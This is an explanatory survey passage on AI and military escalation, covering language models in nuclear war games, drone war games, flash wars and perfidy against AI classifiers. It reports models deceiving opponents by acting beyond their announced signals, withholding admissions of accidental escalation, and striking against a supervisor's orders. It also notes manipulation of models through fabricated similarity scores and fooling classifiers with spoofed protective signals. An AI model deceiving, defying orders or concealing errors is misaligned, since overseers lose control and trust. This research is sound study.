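The weakness is that the models accepted irrelevant evidence. In one version, Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which can't be used to predict how an opponent will act. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more as the score rose. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored it, though at a score of 100% they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively.

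Models also overestimated how similar they were to each other. They often gave different answers to a set of very hard exam questions, but judged themselves highly similar after reading one another's answers and explanations. When Kundu and colleagues used the measured agreement on those questions as the score, the models attacked almost every time. When the score came from the models' own judgments, they achieved on average about 60% of the possible gain from cooperation.

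Two armies that bought the same commercial model might therefore see some restraint from it if each knew which model the other used. But neither would have much reason to believe the other's account of its software, and Kundu and colleagues warn that fabricated similarity scores could be used to manipulate deployed models. An enemy could easily deceive a model that holds fire because of a score based on coin tosses.

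## Language models as opposing leaders in simulated crises

In Chupilkin's game, players could only attack or do nothing. A national leader in a crisis has many options in between, such as a protest, a border raid or a partial withdrawal, and can announce one thing while doing another. Researchers have studied how language models use such options by having them lead opposing states in war games.

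*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in a simulation with eight nations. According to a summary by Fujimoto and Benz, all five escalated early, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most models occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not prevent this behaviour.

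*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared teams drawn from 107 national security experts with language models simulating the responses of such teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their choices considerably.

This tendency may be older than language models. A policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI cites a 2021 finding that heavily computerised war games were more likely to lead to nuclear use. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both 2024 studies, said it was almost as if AI understood "escalation, but not de-escalation", according to the news site The Decoder.

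### Payne's nuclear crisis game

Kenneth Payne, who co-authored the study of prisoner's dilemma tournaments described earlier, ran a more detailed war game for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led opposing fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

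On every turn, both models go through the same steps:

1. Each assesses the crisis, its opponent and its own abilities.
2. It predicts the opponent's next action.
3. It writes a public signal announcing what it will do, and privately chooses an action, which may be different.
4. The program reveals both actions at once and updates the balance of territory.

Neither side learns the other's signal until the turn is over, so a signal can't prevent a clash on the same turn. It matters only through the reputation it gives the sender. Each model can see what its opponent announced and did over the past five turns, and the program keeps a record of major betrayals for longer.

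Unlike in Chupilkin's game, the reasoning comes before the action, and the program passes it on to the later steps. That makes it more likely that the stated reasons influenced the choice, but doesn't prove it.

The models choose from 30 options. They read only verbal descriptions, while the program gives each option a hidden value:

| Value | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
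| 0 | "Return to Start Line", with all forces back in their pre-crisis positions |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven steps from a formal protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Four steps of nuclear signalling and threats |
| 450 | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 575 and 725 | A nuclear attack on a homeland base, or several tactical strikes |
| 850 and 950 | Threats of a strategic nuclear attack |
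| 1,000 | A nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres |

### How much restraint the models showed

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. The most accommodating option they chose was "Return to Start Line", which they picked 45 times, or 6.9% of all choices. Otherwise, they showed restraint by choosing less violent options, without giving anything up.

Mutual restraint lasted longest when GPT-5.2 played itself. The game ran for the full 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons (125). Both copies knew the game would end by turn 40, yet neither escalated sharply at the end. By contrast, all of Chupilkin's games with a known last round ended in war. But the two copies were not at peace, since the options below 125 include every kind of conventional attack, and one side slowly lost territory.

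Press reports focused on nuclear use. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Payne's university, King's College London, titled its announcement *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). Both figures are in Payne's paper. Both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%), and at least one side reached what he calls tactical nuclear use in the same number of games.

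The figure for nuclear use probably overstates the number of games with a deliberate strike. It counts every action valued at 450 or more, but the actions at 850 and 950 are threats. Claude once chose such a threat partly because it stayed "below actual nuclear use". Payne counts three occasions when a side threatened a strategic attack before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The figure also seems to include lesser actions that the game's random accidents raised to 450 or above.

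The models also chose these options on only a small share of their turns. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, notes that even the most aggressive model picked options at 450 or above no more than 11% of the time. An all-out nuclear attack occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2.

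### A reputation for restraint

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced a moderate action and then carried it out. Its opponents came to expect this and escalated to levels it did not match. It lost all four of these games against other models. Over the whole tournament, it made 241 conditional threats, compared with Claude's 34, but often did not carry them out, so opponents learned to discount them.

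GPT-5.2's restraint failed to deter its opponents because it depended too little on their actions. They could attack and still face a restrained player, whereas a tit-for-tat player would have retaliated. GPT-4o mini had the same weakness in the prisoner's dilemma tournaments.

Claude built up trust and then took advantage of it. At low levels of violence, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time. When it chose an action between 200 and 500, it exceeded its signals 70% of the time, and above 500, 60% of the time. On turn 40 of one game against GPT-5.2, Claude announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) but instead threatened to destroy cities (850). Its opponents could see this pattern in the record but didn't adapt to it.

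In one game, restraint by one side did lead to restraint by the other. Both leaders received warnings that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack. Claude doubted the intelligence and opened with "Return to Start Line", and Gemini de-escalated in response. Claude then gradually escalated and won.

Opponents rarely backed down after nuclear threats and strikes. After nuclear-level actions of any kind, including signals, the opponent de-escalated on the next turn 25% of the time. For actions at 450 or above, Payne gives 18% in the main text and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix. He doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated after turns without any nuclear action, so the figures don't show whether the threats had any effect.

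### What a deadline changed

Nine games had no deadline apart from the 40-turn limit. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side that held more territory then won. The table's win counts exclude games between copies of the same model.

| | Wins without deadline | Wins with deadline | Average action without deadline | Average action with deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
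| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 became much more violent when games had a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The other models' results changed largely because they now faced a different kind of opponent.

A losing side has little reason for restraint when it has no turns left to recover. GPT-5.2 made this argument on the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, writing that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It chose a tactical nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won outright.

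Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint. His main example is a game in which it announced a nuclear threat (350) on turn 18 but launched only a conventional assault (80). On turn 19 it chose several tactical nuclear strikes (725), which an accident escalated to all-out nuclear war. Gemini had dismissed its warnings as a bluff. GPT-5.2's signal on turn 19 was also 725, so it announced what it intended to do, but Gemini could not see this in time. Payne leaves open whether the earlier restraint was a trap or GPT-5.2 changed course as the deadline approached.

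The effect of the deadline is also hard to separate from that of the scenario. Two of the four deadline scenarios describe a threat to the state's survival, and one of them tells the leader that success requires "decisive nuclear action". GPT-5.2 also escalated sharply in the other two, which makes it more likely that the deadline itself mattered, but the model played only two games in each.

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's usual restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to give answers that human raters prefer. He thinks this training makes the model reluctant to escalate but doesn't prevent it from escalating. He can't confirm his explanation without access to OpenAI's training data and methods. If he is right, a military that tested such a model only in slow crises would overestimate its restraint.

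### Accidents that nobody admitted

Any action at 125 or above could set off an accident that raised the action by one to three steps. Only the side responsible learned that the escalation was unintended. Accidents happened on 46 turns across 18 of the 21 games.

The program notified the affected model of the accident and prompted it to consider telling its opponent. No model did, though each could have sent an explanation like the German's apology from the parapet. The opponents took the accidents as deliberate aggression.

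The models had some reason not to explain their accidents, since the more violent action gains territory in this game. Some models wrote that an accident had usefully made them look reckless. An explanation would also have been hard to believe from a player such as Claude, whose signals often understated its actions. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* notes that the two accidents that led to all-out war ended the game at once, so no explanation was possible.

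The post also objects that accidents always made actions more violent, never less, and that the paper counts the resulting actions as the models' own behaviour. This affects the comparison between models. Payne contrasts Claude, which never reached all-out nuclear war, with GPT-5.2, which reached it twice, but GPT-5.2 did not choose it either time.

Chance could explain much of this difference. The probability of an accident was 5%, 10% or 15% and rose with the model's own rating of the risk of miscalculation, so a model that recognised the danger was more likely to have accidents. Claude's highest action in ten games was 850, which an accident of two or three steps would have raised to 1,000. If accidents of one, two and three steps are equally likely, the chance of such an accident is between 3.3% and 10% per action. The chance that none of ten such actions has one is then between about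 71% (0.967¹⁰) and 35% (0.9¹⁰).

### Did the rules make concession a losing move?

Payne calls the absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models expect any concession to ruin their reputation. The scoring is a simpler possible explanation.

On each turn, the side with the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. Leaving out some refinements, if A's action has the value a and B's has the value b,

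A's gain = k × (a − b)

B's gain = k × (b − a)

where k is a positive constant. The gains always add up to zero. Whatever B does, A gains more by choosing a higher a. If both sides return to the start line, neither gains anything, and the same is true if both launch tactical nuclear strikes. A truce therefore offers neither side any benefit, as in the zero-sum dogfights.

Suppose B launches a full-scale conventional assault (value 80). If A returns to the start line, it loses 80k. If it proposes a ceasefire (value −15) and the formula treats negative values like the others, it loses 95k. Complete surrender ends the game in defeat. A smaller concession could help A only if B responded by lowering its own level, and in a zero-sum game B has no good reason to do so.

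Both sides lose forces in the fighting. If both launch tactical nuclear strikes, they lose roughly 23% of their conventional forces in that turn. But the side with more territory wins, so these losses affect the outcome only if they weaken a side later. The score does not count the people killed.

Under another rule, a threat of strategic attack counts as only 350 until either side has used a nuclear weapon, after which it counts in full. Payne added the rule to preserve the line between conventional and nuclear war, but it gives a side that relies on threats a reason to use nuclear weapons first.

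The written scenarios have a similar effect, since all seven describe grave consequences for a leader who backs down or loses. In one game, Claude justified a nuclear threat by citing "the instruction that 'this opportunity may not come again'". Payne treats such reasoning as support for the theory that rising powers seize their chance before it passes, but in this case Claude was repeating its briefing.

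Because the rules made concession a losing move, the models' refusal to concede is weak evidence about how they would behave if peace could benefit both sides. But the rules don't explain all of their behaviour. GPT-5.2 played under the same scoring and still held back in the games without a deadline, even though it kept losing.

### Games with other goals

The closest thing to a replication is *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* by League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Its AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu.

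In the first version, the two states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons to see whether this would cause escalation. The players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, Red had an explicit objective to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

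This suggests the goal matters more than the weapons available. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't name their models. They also can't tell whether the difference from Payne's results comes from the goals or from the freely written moves. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, varying the two factors separately.

*Welfare Diplomacy*, which Mukobi and colleagues published in 2023, is a variant of the board game Diplomacy that rewards players for disarming. Players fight over supply centres that support their armies and fleets. Each year, a player earns points equal to its supply centres minus its military units. A player with five centres and five units earns nothing, but if it disbands three units, it earns three points a year. Peace can therefore leave every player better off. Language models achieved good results for the group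 as a whole, but an aggressive player could exploit them.

Because the two games are scored differently, only *Welfare Diplomacy* tests cooperation between opponents. It can show whether models find an outcome that benefits both sides, and whether they can defend it. Payne's game can show whether a model holds back when doing so means losing the game.

### Reducing escalation with prompts and settings

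If the wording of a goal can lead to nuclear war in a simulation, other wording might prevent it. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested two simple interventions that require little expertise. In their war game, each nation could choose from 27 actions a day for 14 days. They report promising initial results in controlling escalation.

They used a small model without safety training because they expected it to escalate more often than the models most people use. This left more escalation to reduce, so the effect may be smaller in other models. They suggest trying other simple changes to a model's settings and prompts.

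The language of the prompt might also affect a model's restraint. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) investigates whether cultural associations in a language's training text can strengthen restraint. Changing the language could also weaken it, since earlier research found that non-English prompts can bypass a model's safety mechanisms.

These methods take little effort, but they are also easy to reverse. Whoever writes the instructions for a military adviser can remove a request for caution as easily as add one, and the opposing state cannot tell which they have done. A prompt may therefore help a commander who already wants restraint, but the opposing state has little reason to rely on it.

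### What such games reveal about real conflict

Panda and Reddie (2026) raise the main objection in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They argue that a war game is a method for studying human judgment under pressure, and that games between models provide data about models but very little about how people would handle a nuclear crisis.

They are also not surprised that the models escalate. Much of the published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and far less is about how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on public text would therefore learn mostly about escalation. This is plausible, but it doesn't easily explain why League and Dawson's players avoided war until Red had a new objective.

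The objection seems right for human crises. It is weaker when the question is how opposing AI systems would treat each other, because researchers then need data about models. League and Dawson similarly want to extend the definition of a war game to cover any decision-maker, since they expect teams of people and AI to make more of these decisions.

A model may not behave the same way outside the game as inside it. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic war games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model was apparently reproducing history instead of responding to its situation. Running the same model a thousand times would not remove such a bias.

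More detailed scenarios can produce different results. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay argues that abstract games such as Payne's offer limited insight into real escalation. He simulated several conflicts, including one over Taiwan in 2030, with hundreds of repetitions. Nuclear first use usually came when a side was about to lose a conventional campaign, and it usually remained limited. The most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining amid severe damage. But Keay gave the model selected doctrine and historical cases and had it explicitly weigh escalation against restraint, so the more limited violence may partly reflect these instructions.

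Payne anticipated some of these critics' points. He agrees that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions, but he told Axios he is concerned that the models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), an essay for his university, he adds that militaries will soon use AI in combat decisions lower on the escalation ladder, where deception and risk-taking also matter.

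He also addresses the worry that the Cold War setting steered the models. The same setting produced three very different styles of play, and each model kept its style whichever state it led. This is good evidence that the setting did not dictate their behaviour, but the setting may still have made all of them more aggressive.

Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. He also accepts that simulations are useful only if researchers know where models reason like people and where they don't, but his tournament had no human players for comparison.

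## War games in which people command autonomous forces

Armed forces will probably keep people in overall command and let them decide how much authority to give the machines. War games with human players can test this arrangement, but the results of the best-known games seem to conflict. In a game run by RAND, an American research organisation, attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft escalated into a missile attack on two fleets. In games run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, players who had lost a drone refused to start a war over it.

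### A blockade in East Asia

RAND ran a war game for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). It was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and American allies such as Japan had deployed large numbers of AI systems. China left many battlefield decisions to AI, but it had modernised slowly and still had people aboard much of its equipment. In the American and Japanese forces, people made most of the decisions and machines were sent to the front.

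Fukuda lists the main moves in a 2020 article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser. This had little effect because the carrier was not very modern.
2. The United States and Japan held a large exercise around the disputed Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences in fully autonomous mode. China only watched.
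3. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could see no point in this, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship.
5. The United States and Japan sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
6. The United States and Japan sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
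7. China fired missiles at both fleets around the islands, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory.

The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

Fukuda suggests that China's attacks in moves 4 and 5 may have looked low-risk because nobody was aboard the targets. If so, the escalation was inadvertent, meaning that China attacked deliberately but did not expect the other side to see the attacks as escalation.

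In RAND's analysis, the risk of escalation depends on whether people or machines make the decisions and which of them do the fighting. Escalation is least likely when people decide and machines fight, because people can stop to think and losing a machine kills nobody. It is most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire, which was roughly China's position in the game. The United States and Japan had the safer arrangement, but it left them reacting to China, which largely chose when to escalate.

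RAND also reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Fukuda's account doesn't clearly identify a move where this happened. He puts more emphasis on the puzzling one-port blockade and on how easy it seemed to attack something with nobody aboard. The first deaths followed a decision by the side that relied mainly on human judgment. Based on his account, the game is better evidence about misunderstanding than about speed.

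Players also changed their weapons' autonomy settings to signal resolve, since automation can make a threat more believable. The autonomous missile defences may have discouraged a direct attack in move 2, but China soon pressured Japan in another way.

Crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, according to RAND. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, recalls an older explanation, Glenn Snyder's "plate-glass window". An attacker has to go through troops stationed in its path, and attacking them is sure to bring their country into the war. Destroying an uncrewed ship is less likely to do so.

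RAND calls the report exploratory and recommends playing more scenarios. A single game can show that a path to war is possible, but not how likely it is, and other players might never have tried the blockade. RAND also had no matching game with ordinary crewed forces, so it is unclear whether the autonomy caused the escalation. Later designs address this through random assignment. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, for example, describes 2023 crisis games that varied what experienced players knew about a rival's use of AI.

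### How a flash war would start

A "flash war" is a war that grows out of automatic replies before people can intervene. Neither side's program has to be reckless.

Suppose two fleets each keep as many drones in the air as they count on the enemy's side, and fire if that count exceeds 100. Their cautious designers made the sensors treat doubtful contacts as hostile, so each fleet overcounts the other by 10%. Each fleet takes one second to respond to the other.

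1. Fleet A sends up 10 drones for a routine patrol.
2. Fleet B counts 11 and sends up 11.
3. Fleet A counts 12 and raises its own number to 12. Every further reply is again about 10% larger than the last.
4. After about 25 seconds, one fleet counts more than 100 enemy drones and fires.

An officer who needs 30 seconds to understand the first alarm is too late. If human staffs had followed the same rules but taken half a day to reply each time, the process would have lasted about twelve days, long enough for someone to telephone the other side.

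Suppose one side responds with *a* times the force used against it, and the other with *b* times. Each full round multiplies the force by *a* × *b*, so the exchange grows if the product is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. If a fleet has *a* = 0.9 and its enemy has *b* = 1.1, the product is 0.99 and the exchange slowly dies out. If the enemy instead has *b* = 1.2, the product is 1.08 and the exchange escalates. Neither side can check this alone, because each knows only its own multiplier.

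Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva make a similar point about AI agents in a 2025 essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Agents that each work as intended can still behave dangerously together, but developers mostly test their own agents separately. They propose neutral test environments where agents from different companies can interact. That could work for commercial products, but two hostile militaries using such an environment would have to reveal how their weapons respond.

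### The crash of 6 May 2010

The name "flash war" comes from the "flash crash" on the American stock market. According to the SIPRI essay, escalating interactions between high-speed trading programs contributed to a 15-minute crash that cost about $1 trillion.

The American regulators' investigation found a loop much like the one between the two fleets. A large investor used a program that aimed to sell futures contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Tying sales to volume is normally a sensible way to avoid swamping the market. But high-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell even faster.

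During the crash, the exchange's software stopped trading in those futures for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. The stock exchanges later cancelled many of the most extreme trades. In a war between two fleets, no authority could stop both sides at once, and nobody could undo the sinking of a ship.

In other respects a war should unfold more slowly than a market crash. A trading program can sell thousands of contracts in a second, while drones take time to fly anywhere and missiles run out. The example of the two fleets ignores these limits. They matter less in cyberspace, where the SIPRI essay sets its military example. In it, one state's attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks get it further into a network, and the other state's defending agent learns that hitting back protects the network better than passive defence. Each has learned to do its job well, but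 without human oversight the two could end up in a spiral of attacks with effects outside the network.

People can also escalate because they fear a fast war. Burgess Laird, who contributed to the RAND report, argues in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that a state that expects to lose a war fought at machine speed has a reason to strike first. He also warns that if one side reduces its operations to make room for talks, weapons programmed to exploit every opportunity might respond to the lull by attacking. Sending up fewer drones would have lowered the enemy's count in the two-fleet example, but it could make the fighting worse against the weapons Laird describes.

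### How much control leaders would give up

A flash war can only happen if leaders have let machines decide when to fire. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from a roundtable in the Texas National Security Review, gives reasons to doubt that they would, though it is mainly about nuclear weapons. Leaders want to keep control over escalation, and militaries test their systems to make sure they work. Software that detects an attack sooner could even give leaders more time to think. The Belfer Center at Harvard likewise expects American leaders to limit autonomous weapons during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan because of the risk of escalation.

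The main concern in the roundtable article is overconfidence, which it predicts will be greatest when a technology is new. It cites experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people who had no aid. Those with the aid missed events it had not flagged, and followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. An officer might therefore fail to stop a flash war even with several minutes to do so.

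But some people do overrule the machine. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

According to the article, states will take fewer risks with AI the more confident they are in their second-strike capability, or ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The same reasoning probably applies to conventional fleets. A navy can wait for a human decision if its fleet would survive the first salvo, but it has a strong reason to automate its reply if it expects to lose most of its ships in a minute.

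### What players did after losing an aircraft

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether people retaliate less when a drone is shot down than when a crewed aircraft is. He randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each acting as a US military planning cell. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia has shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over neighbouring Dakastan, a US ally, and the wreckage has fallen inside Katunia. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

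Four teams were told that they had lost an MQ-1 Predator drone, and the other three were told that they had lost a crewed MC-12 and all four people aboard. Everything else in the scenario was the same.

| | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crew (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed a military strike | 0 | 3 |
| Proposed sending forces to the crash site | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |

Lin-Greenberg notes that seven games are too few for proper statistical inference, but luck is an unlikely explanation for the difference between the teams. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes anyway, the chance that those three were the ones that lost a crew would be 1 in 35, since there are 35 ways to choose three teams out of seven. The zero in the table is weaker evidence that drone losses never lead to strikes. If each drone team had an even chance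 of proposing one, all four would still refrain one time in 16.

The teams' discussions fit the results. Players who had lost a drone made jokes, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill. The same team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." On a team that had lost a crew, an Army colonel said that "the gloves are off". But the teams spent less time on anger than on practical matters, mainly how to prevent the next attack without starting a war. Teams that proposed strikes tried to limit them. One chose a single missile site and planned to fire from friendly airspace, and another picked aircraft hangars to keep casualties low.

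The drone teams worried more than Lin-Greenberg had expected that doing nothing about the shootdown would invite further attacks. Their proposals included diplomatic protests, a higher alert level and a show of force near the disputed area. One team threatened to use force next time and planned to send fighter jets to escort future drones. The jets' pilots would be within range of the same missiles, so the next shootdown might kill one of them.

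In these games, the teams that lost a crewed aircraft had also lost four people, so the results don't distinguish the effect of the aircraft type from the effect of the deaths. To separate the two, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose one of five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so an attack on people seems to matter even if no one dies.

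All the participants played the American side and no one played Katunia, so the games measure only the first reprisal and can't show whether the two sides would keep escalating. Civilian leaders might also weigh public opinion more heavily than the participants did. The drones had remote pilots, but this probably makes little difference to the result, since losing an autonomous aircraft wouldn't kill a crew either.

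### Iran, June 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. Relations were already tense because President Trump had pulled the United States out of the nuclear agreement with Iran. "We had nobody in the drone," Trump said that day, adding that a crew would have made "a big, big difference".

The next day he wrote that he had stopped a retaliatory strike ten minutes before it was due. A general had told him it would kill 150 people, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of a drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

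The World (2022) concludes that the incident didn't start a wider war because the Global Hawk was a drone. That is plausible, and Trump's own words support it. But the expected Iranian deaths mattered too, and by his account the strike nearly went ahead. A program with a fixed rule to destroy any missile site that fired on an American aircraft would have carried out the strike.

Two incidents between Turkey and Russia allow a closer comparison. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded with airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

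### More clashes, fewer reprisals

Lin-Greenberg says in MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* that governments are more willing to use drones in disputes and less likely to retaliate when they lose them. In another war game, he found that players were also more willing to shoot down a rival's drone. Drones may therefore cause more first clashes but make each one less likely to lead to a deadly reprisal.

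The expected number of deadly reprisals is the number of clashes multiplied by the chance that each provokes one. Suppose, for illustration, that crewed patrols lead to 2 clashes a year, each with a 30% chance of provoking a reprisal. That gives 0.6 reprisals a year. If drones replace the crews and the chance falls to 3%, 10 clashes a year would give 0.3 reprisals and 30 would give 0.9. In this example, drones reduce reprisals only if clashes increase less than tenfold. Neither Lin-Greenberg nor RAND measured these quantities for real forces.

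The 3% would also have to stay the same from one clash to the next. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to provoke stronger responses, and expects this to happen sooner if a state has few drones. In RAND's game, the United States and Japan killed a submarine crew only after China had destroyed an uncrewed cargo ship and several uncrewed aircraft. The two sets of results differ largely because Lin-Greenberg's players were responding to a single loss, while RAND's were responding to a campaign.

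The most important condition is probably who decides on the reprisal. In Lin-Greenberg's games people had half an hour to argue about it, and Trump changed his mind minutes before the reprisal he had planned. They held back because they judged that the loss of a machine did not justify killing people. An automatic reply includes no such judgment unless the designers have written one into the rule. If the reply is automatic and fast, taking the crew off the aircraft does little to prevent a flash war.

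It also matters how close people are to the fighting, because deaths caused by a machine's mistake are harder to dismiss than the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. *Human vs. Machine* gave experts a scenario in which a US carrier group faced Chinese militia vessels and the president ordered a new AI weapon set to fully automatic fire. The weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the players had to recommend what to do next.

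Sacks considers how an automatic response might prevent the first clash. In his example, a state blockades an area with autonomous vessels that fire on any foreign craft within a set distance, and the other side approaches in crewed ships. The blockade is most stable if the weapons reliably do what their owner intends and the other side knows it, because the approaching captain then knows where the danger begins and can stop. If the weapons are unreliable and the warning is unclear, neither side knows what will happen when a ship comes near. Because machines make the decision and people are in the line of fire, a single failure of the software or the warning could kill a ship's crew. RAND considered this combination of machine decisions and human exposure the most likely to escalate.

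## Protected signals and machines that fake them

The laws of war forbid attacks on medical vehicles, the wounded and surrendering soldiers, even when an attack would help win a battle. An autonomous weapon can follow these rules only if it recognises the people and vehicles they cover. It may have to rely on a protected signal, a sign such as a red cross or a transponder code that obliges an enemy not to attack.

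Many of these people show no such signal. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, suggest that drones could use their cameras to recognise people who are wounded or surrendering. The software would have to distinguish a wounded soldier lying in a ditch from one waiting there in ambush, whom the law does not protect. The Belfer Center describes warning systems that detect the symbols on humanitarian sites, among other things, and can pause an attack. An enemy that knows which signs such software detects can try to imitate them.

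### A false medical convoy

White, Kwik and Velenczei (2026), in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*, imagine this case:

1. At dusk, an AI surveillance system detects a convoy on a contested road.
2. It classifies the convoy as medical. The vehicles send humanitarian transponder codes, move as an evacuation would, and have digital signatures that match a register of protected vehicles.
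3. It recommends holding fire, and a second system, which controls the weapons, accepts the recommendation.
4. Minutes later the vehicles, which are uncrewed carriers, release attack drones that cause casualties among the unprepared defenders.

Both of the defenders' systems worked as intended, and no person misread a signal. White and his co-authors ask whether this is perfidy, the war crime of inviting an enemy to trust in legal protection in order to betray that trust and do harm.

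### Article 37 and a deceived machine

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty and dispute which harms count. Deception counts as perfidy only if the deceiver invites the adversary's confidence, leads him to believe that the law requires protection, and intends to betray that confidence.

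The required harm is easy to establish in the convoy case because the drones hurt people, but it would be missing if they had destroyed only uncrewed vehicles. The Case Matrix Network, which collects legal material on international crimes, quotes a commentary by Cottier that counts such acts as perfidious only if they kill or wound members of the enemy's nation or army. A battle in which machines deceived and destroyed only other machines would therefore fall outside Article 37. It could still violate Article 38, which forbids improper use of the red cross and other protective signals even if nobody is harmed. In *The Case for Attempted Perfidy*, Corn (2023) argues for punishing attempts as well, to strengthen deterrence. Such a rule could cover a fake convoy whose drones all missed.

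The carriers openly invited confidence by sending recognised codes. But an attacker could also send a signal that sounds like random noise to a person but that the enemy's classifier labels "medical convoy". White and colleagues argue that deliberately causing this error is equivalent to displaying a false emblem. That seems right if the attacker was aiming for a protected category. The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* shows a T-shirt with a pattern that stops an AI system from detecting the wearer. This is closer to ordinary camouflage, which is lawful, because a soldier wearing the shirt claims no legal protection. He would be claiming it if the pattern made the software label him a medic.

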